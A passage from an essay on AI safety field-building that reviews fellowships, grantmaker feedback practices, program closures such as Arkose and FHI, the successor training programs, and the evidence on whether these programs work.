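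The round ran at nearly the same time as MATS and shared some of its mentors. When a reader asked how to choose between them, Constellation cited its different advisers and the chance to talk with the researchers in its office. Two fellows, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, worked with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, a widely read account of how advanced AI might arrive. They later helped found an organisation together.

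Astra had no second round in 2024 or the first half of 2025. Constellation's *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*, an older version of its website, listed Astra under "Past programs" without an explanation. The same list included Redwood's MLAB bootcamp with a note that there were no current plans to run it again, but had no such note for Astra. Constellation's programs at that point included a year-long salaried residency for experienced people and visits for professionals already working on its subjects. Constellation had probably decided to put its space and staff into people further along in their careers, but this is an inference from the list.

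Constellation invited applications for the second round of its Astra Fellowship in a notice that the University of Southern California forwarded to its computer science students in September 2025 (*Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity*). The round began in January 2026, two years after the first. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, over 80% of the first cohort were by then working full-time in AI safety. That figure makes poor results an unlikely reason for the pause, although Constellation had an interest in reporting a high success rate.

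Astra came back longer and better funded. Fellows received $8,400 a month for five months, and those doing experiments also had about $15,000 a month for computing. That is roughly $117,000 for each experimental fellow, so the sum that would have kept Arkose open for a year would have paid for fewer than two. The January round still accepted people with no background in AI safety. For the round from September 2026 to February 2027, Constellation added a stream in strategy and governance. It asks applicants to that stream for previous involvement in the field and names MATS alumni among the junior people it wants, so that stream, at least, is for people who have already entered the field by another route.

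### The argument over silence

Many applicants, like Arkose, are unsure why they were rejected, and grantmakers have defended the lack of detailed feedback that causes this. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), Zhang, who later answered questions for the LTFF during its shortage, argued that detailed feedback is rarely worth a grantmaker's time. Zhang's reasoning was that the best grants do so much more good than the marginal ones that an hour is better spent finding or helping a very good project than explaining a refusal. Zhang added that when suitable projects are refused, the reason is usually the applicant or the match between applicant and project. Few people want to put that in writing to a stranger, and the applicant would find it hard to act on.

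The LTFF did not fund about 600 applications in the year to March 2023. Spending an hour explaining each decision would have taken all the time that two or three managers, each working five hours a week, gave the fund that year. The fund was already slow to answer, and other applicants would have waited longer.

Applicants tend to reply that the lack of feedback puts the burden on them instead. *Grantmakers should give more feedback* is by an organiser who went to a funder's office hours at a London conference in 2022 to ask about an application, found the answer polite but unhelpful, and met many others with the same complaint. *Making it easier for decision-makers to give feedback* is by an adviser to EA Funds, which runs the LTFF. As a newcomer, the adviser had been desperate to know why applications failed and could not work out what to do next, but as a decision-maker broadly accepted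 Zhang's account of the drawbacks of giving feedback.

Apart's complaint is harder to answer because it concerns the quality of the decision. Its leaders often learned of a grantmaker's concerns only after the rejection, and believed they had good answers. If they were right, a short conversation beforehand would have helped the funder too. They may have been too confident, since applicants nearly always think they have good answers. But a grantmaker with a specific doubt can email one question in far less time than it takes to write a full explanation afterwards.

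Silence also misleads other donors, as it did with AI Safety Support. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) describes the problem from the funders' side: a donor who funds what others have refused may end up with the projects that have hidden faults. The donor usually can't tell whether earlier funders never looked at a project or refused it, or whether their reasons for refusing were good, bad, or ones the donor doesn't share. According to the essay, donors shouldn't always assume the worst, and funders refuse projects mainly because they believe the expected results don't justify the cost. It would have been useful to know whether funders refused Arkose for this reason. If they had, a donor who valued senior researchers more highly than the big funders did could have supported it with a clear conscience, while a donor who suspected hidden harm would have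 stayed away.

People also speculate when funders don't explain their decisions. During Apart's campaign, one commenter wondered whether Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support and other funders had followed. The commenter believed this had happened to a policy group that had just run out of money. Apart replied that Open Philanthropy had not withdrawn any support and had made several small grants that were pivotal to Apart's work. Another reader said that funders who were happy to disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered supporting the policy group and had declined for their own reasons.

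*David Kristoffersson's quick takes* proposes that AI safety funders score each application on the reasons it did well or badly, and publish the totals. This would take less time than writing individual letters, since a grantmaker who has just made a decision could do the scoring in a minute or two. Arkose would still not have known its own scores, but it might have learned whether funders were generally rejecting field-building proposals for weak evidence, high cost or possible harm. The totals would be less informative about an unusual project like Arkose.

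More funders would also reduce the damage from one unexplained refusal. The LTFF has long provided some of that alternative funding. In *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, a fundraising argument, the fund estimates that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work, so Arkose's request would have paid for about two. But by mid-2026 the LTFF was in a transitional period and warned that its grants might be late. BlueDot began making small, fast grants that year, and Lightcone Commons, a new fund with about $20 million, planned four rounds a year with decisions two months after each deadline. Both started too late for Arkose. Lightcone Commons has new people judging proposals, but its initial money comes from mostly the same donors, including Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the LTFF.

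## What the field lost and what successors took over

People joined entry programs to find out whether research suited them, learn skills, earn a credential that employers recognise, meet collaborators, get advice without knowing anyone in the field, or have time to choose a question. Arkose mainly offered advice, so the field lost little else when it ended, but the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had offered most of these things at once. How much the field lost depends on who else offered them, and to whom.

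### What AI Safety Camp gave its participants

An independent alignment researcher made the most direct attempt to separate these benefits by interviewing some of AI Safety Camp's participants and mentors in early 2022. Before the interviews, the researcher thought that about 35% of the camp's value was signalling (showing employers what you can do), 25% was research output and 15% was learning. Afterwards the estimate was about 35% testing fit, 30% signalling and 15% research output, with smaller benefits making up the rest. Participants knew the camp was short and chose modest projects they could be proud of. They often valued what they learned about themselves more than what they learned about AI. Some decided alignment research was not for them, which the researcher counted as a success.

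These percentages are the impressions of one researcher who had a small sample and had not managed to speak to the organisers. But Remmelt Ellen later replied that the weights matched his own impression of the first five camps. He was raising money for the program, so he had no obvious reason to agree that research was such a small part of it. If the estimate is roughly right, the funders and critics who judged the camp by its papers considered about a seventh of what it did.

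The interviews also showed that participants had typically thought about AI safety for one to three years and had about as much research experience as a new doctoral student. Mentors helped them less than the researcher had expected, because most put in few hours and mainly helped with the final report. Participants also tended to think they would prefer to work online, although they had not tried both formats. A group of students with little supervision and no building could therefore provide much of what the camp did, which helps explain why similar programs have been fairly easy to start.

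### What people in the field credit

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people already in the field about what had brought them there, as Rose describes in *Introduction & Takeaways*. Staff and their advisers invited only people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good, mostly in work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety. Respondents named up to four things in their lives that had most increased their expected positive impact. They then rated 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups, and could say if any had done harm.

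FHI was among the highest-scoring influences on several measures, alongside the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and university groups. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was in a second tier. The best scorer got about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total, although staff had thought it plausible that a few efforts would matter over 100 times as much as the rest. Respondents seldom owed their careers to a single program, so closing any one program probably removed only a small part of what was bringing people into the field.

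The survey is less informative about the workshops that MIRI and CFAR ran together. When a respondent credited one of these, Open Philanthropy gave half the credit to each organisation. It published only the ten highest scorers on each measure because it worried that readers would judge low scorers too harshly, when some had not been active at the right time. Leaving out the lower scores was fair to the organisations, but outsiders cannot use the survey to see how much the workshops mattered.

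Rose thinks most of the influences the survey recorded date from 2015 to 2018, before many of the programs that later closed had begun. Rose also calls the results "primarily data about success stories". Someone who attended a workshop, disliked it and left for another career would not have been invited to take the survey.

The funder ran the survey again in 2023, with 329 respondents. Asya Bergal, who works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds this kind of work, published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Sixty per cent of respondents named something her team was funding among their four main influences. University groups came first with 82 mentions (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours with 66 (20%). Nine people named FHI, seven named Redwood's MLAB or REMIX, six named SERI MATS and five named the online course AGI Safety Fundamentals. AI Safety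 Camp and AI Safety Support are not on the published list, which includes only answers with at least five mentions.

Seven mentions is a small number, but Redwood had only about 100 to 120 places across its three rounds. Even if no other participants would have named those rounds, that is about one mention for every 15 places. University groups reach far more people, most of them less committed. The comparison is biased toward Redwood, which was highly selective and worked in the same building as the funder that drew up the survey, so its alumni were unusually likely to be invited.

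Bergal wrote to persuade people to take jobs in this kind of work, and the survey was partly a check on her own team's grants. Most of the career stories she adds come from people who did very well, and a rejected applicant who gave up would not have been asked for one. The stories do show how people found another way in after being turned down. Ryan Kidd, for example, applied to FHI without success, joined the pilot round of SERI MATS, and has helped run MATS since late 2022.

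### What is still on offer

People can more easily test whether research suits them than they could in 2018, at least if the research consists of experiments on language models. They can enter a weekend Apart hackathon, and *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* also lists a 30-hour project course from BlueDot. SPAR, AI Safety Camp and MARS, a Cambridge AI Safety Hub program that starts with a week in person, offer longer part-time trials. The short programs suit engineering better than theory, because people can finish an experiment in a weekend but may need months to learn whether they can make progress on a conceptual problem. Refine was meant to give people those months, and its replacement, MATS, is hard to get into.

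ARENA has taken over most of the teaching that MLAB did. Applicants it rejects can work through the same material online and join study groups on its Slack. There seems to be no replacement for the Center for AI Safety's summer course, which paid undergraduates to learn deep learning from the beginning, although free teaching materials are plentiful.

Training in theoretical work disappeared for longer. After MIRI's last summer program in 2019, mathematicians seem to have had no regular equivalent until 2026, although Refine and early rounds of MATS took some of the same people. In April 2026 Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, began a month-long course in London with a stipend of $5,000. It accepted 16 of 40 applicants, a far higher share than most fellowships accept. Of its 20 daily modules, one is on agent foundations and another on idealised agents, while many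 of the rest cover the theory of how neural networks learn. The course is therefore broader than MIRI's program and closer to current AI systems. Iliad (2026) has also published the exercises, with solutions, for people studying alone.

Graduates of the course can go on to a research fellowship, which Iliad ran that summer with PrincInt. Iliad then announced three more cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks, starting between October and December 2026. Dovetail (2026) offered a ten-week agent foundations fellowship for roughly four people, though MIRI's 2015 workshops were small too. ARIA, a British government research agency, funded the Dovetail fellowship, so applicants had to live in the United Kingdom.

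Programs now offer more credentials than ever, but admission is competitive. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, says programs like its own accept 1% to 5% of applicants. The *Roadmap* guide estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person on a full-time paid fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference or the equivalent. Newcomers therefore need a credential to get into these fellowships, and many earn their first through unpaid part-time programs.

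So many people now finish technical fellowships that having done one may also impress employers less. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about their hiring needs. It found plenty of junior candidates but too few experienced people who could supervise them. MATS called this a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it has an interest in the answer, but other recent reviews of hiring agree.

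Collaborators are harder to replace with a website. When respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey could name individuals they had dealt with directly, they gave those people about 30% of the credit, second only to organisations at 40%. In one of Bergal's stories, Max went to a retreat expecting to spend three days in the San Francisco Bay Area. Another guest offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He stayed six weeks, became an intern at Redwood, and there got to know the person who later hired him.

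On-site fellowships still produce meetings like that. In online programs, according to the *Roadmap* guide, people mostly talk to their mentor and their own team. For mathematicians, the nearest thing to MIRI's workshops is a conference series. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited about 35 people to the third conference, held over five days at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. It is for discussing research on agency rather than teaching newcomers. Kairos now runs workshops for students, but nobody seems to be flying in working programmers for a free retreat with researchers, as AI Risk for Computer Scientists did.

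Successors partly cover advice that doesn't depend on an adviser's contacts. The *Advisors* (2026) list, updated in March 2026, shows AI Safety Quest as active, so its volunteers, who one admirer hoped would take over from AI Safety Support, are still taking calls. 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* invites people to apply for a call with a human adviser, but the organisation does not accept everyone. In September 2026 it also opened an AI adviser that requires no application. Addison, Luca and Cheng (2026), in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*, note that it can start at once, talk for as long as the user likes and search every post on the organisation's job board. This removes the queue that made human advice scarce, but the AI adviser probably can't write to a colleague to recommend the person, as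 a well-connected human adviser does after a good call.

Nobody seems to have taken over Arkose's outreach to senior machine learning researchers. A spring 2026 review of the field's hiring lists services that advise experienced professionals, such as Successif and High Impact Professionals, but finds no way to reach large numbers of them. Given the shortage of supervisors, this is probably the most serious gap.

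The clearest loss is time to choose a question. FHI's scholars had two years and could change direction several times. Fellows in the closest descendant, GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, also choose their own topic, but they spend only two weeks exploring before they settle on a proposal with a supervisor. People changing careers can apply to Coefficient Giving or BlueDot for a grant to work on their own, but without the colleagues that FHI provided. It is unclear how much the loss matters, because FHI's scholars often found the freedom hard to use.

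### Why the loss is hard to measure

All of this describes what programs offer, but it would be more useful to know what they change. BlueDot's figures for its 2022 course show that the number of alumni working in the field can be much larger than the number who are there because of the course. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 of 342 alumni (36%) were working roughly full-time on AI safety. Eighteen of them already were when they applied, which leaves 105 (31%). Of those, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, and 20 (6% of alumni) had not. BlueDot believes most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 may have entered sooner or done better because of it, but many would have entered anyway.

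Few programs publish enough to allow even that subtraction. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) checked the published claims of 17 programs. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their figures. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in the programs, though the post offers help with designing a better study.

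MATS publishes more evidence of its impact than most programs. In an older alumni survey, about 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, and MATS reported that it had brought publication forward by more than six months for 10%. But fewer than half of the alumni replied, and 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this determined would have found another way into the field. According to an analysis of MATS's 2025 survey, which 123 alumni answered, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

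Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants a program barely accepted with those it barely rejected. Near the cutoff the ranking is mostly chance, so any later difference between the groups should come from the program. A researcher could look up who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision without surveying anyone.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the admissions cutoff requires a large sample. If 60% of those above it and 45% of those below it were in the field after 18 months, a study would need about 170 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Redwood's first bootcamp had 28 participants in total, and Refine had a single small cohort. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling several programs. Most of the programs that closed were too small to measure alone, and nobody is left to retrieve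 their applications, so it is too late to study them this way.

Organisers raised other objections in the replies. Kidd wrote that MATS aims mainly to get strong people into the field faster, and that Coefficient Giving has made detailed evaluations of MATS that it has not published. Someone from ML4Good said a cohort of 15 is mostly for its best three members, and that a comparison at the cutoff would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points can be right, and the comparison would still help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places.

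Alumni getting jobs in AI safety does not show whether the field gained. If an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken the job, the program has changed who works in AI safety but not how much work gets done. Thomas-Walters found no program that had asked employers about this. Similarly, a bootcamp's closure may have kept would-be participants out of AI safety careers without harming the field.

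### Whether much was lost

There is good evidence that the field lost little in technical skills and governance research. MLAB's approach, FHI's governance team and organisers such as Buck Shlegeris all continued elsewhere, and there are far more training places now than when any of these programs closed. The evidence that weaker programs gave way to stronger ones is good only for Refine, whose organiser named MATS as a better alternative. Nothing better had replaced AI Safety Support or Arkose when they closed.

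Some people also doubt that early training is still worth much. In a reply to Bergal's post, one commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people who started on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems at research, and said they would already give beginners less priority. Others answered that people contribute in many ways besides research, and that capable people will use the same systems. Given how fast AI is progressing, the commenter's worry is reasonable for programs starting now, but it applies much less to a bootcamp that closed in 2022, whose students would have had several years to work.

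The field may have lost places for outsiders. One participant in AI Safety Camp was a 61-year-old novelist who joined because that year's projects included a tabletop role-playing game about alignment. The novelist made friends in the field, learned how little they had understood, and planned to use the experience in their next book. A program with a 3% acceptance rate probably wouldn't make room for someone like that. Outsiders can now take BlueDot's courses and consult an AI adviser for free, and more people do so than ever attended the closed programs. But attention from people in the field has become scarcer relative to the number who want it. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) offers programs model letters that direct rejected applicants to other help, which suggests that many now get only a letter.

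The field's loss of theoretical training was probably temporary, lasting from about 2020 to 2026, but the students who would have filled the training places have since done something else. MIRI changed its mind about whether the field needed more such students.

There is less evidence that the field lost organisers because of the closures. Experienced organisers are scarce. Bergal reports that Constellation is looking for a chief executive and that Kairos is hiring, and MATS (2026) has added a track for people who want to found organisations or do field-building. But only a small number of organisers, including JJ Hepburn, stopped running programs, while demand for organisers has grown many times over, so most of the shortage would exist even without the closures.

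Lost lessons are easier to document. The missing account of REMIX is one example, and the Center for AI Safety does not seem to have published a follow-up on its summer students' careers. AI Safety Support surveyed people who wanted help, but one of its organisers had to leave a few months later and never analysed the answers. Somebody else eventually did, in *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*. In a comment there, the former organiser added from memory that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for help that already existed but that they had not heard of.
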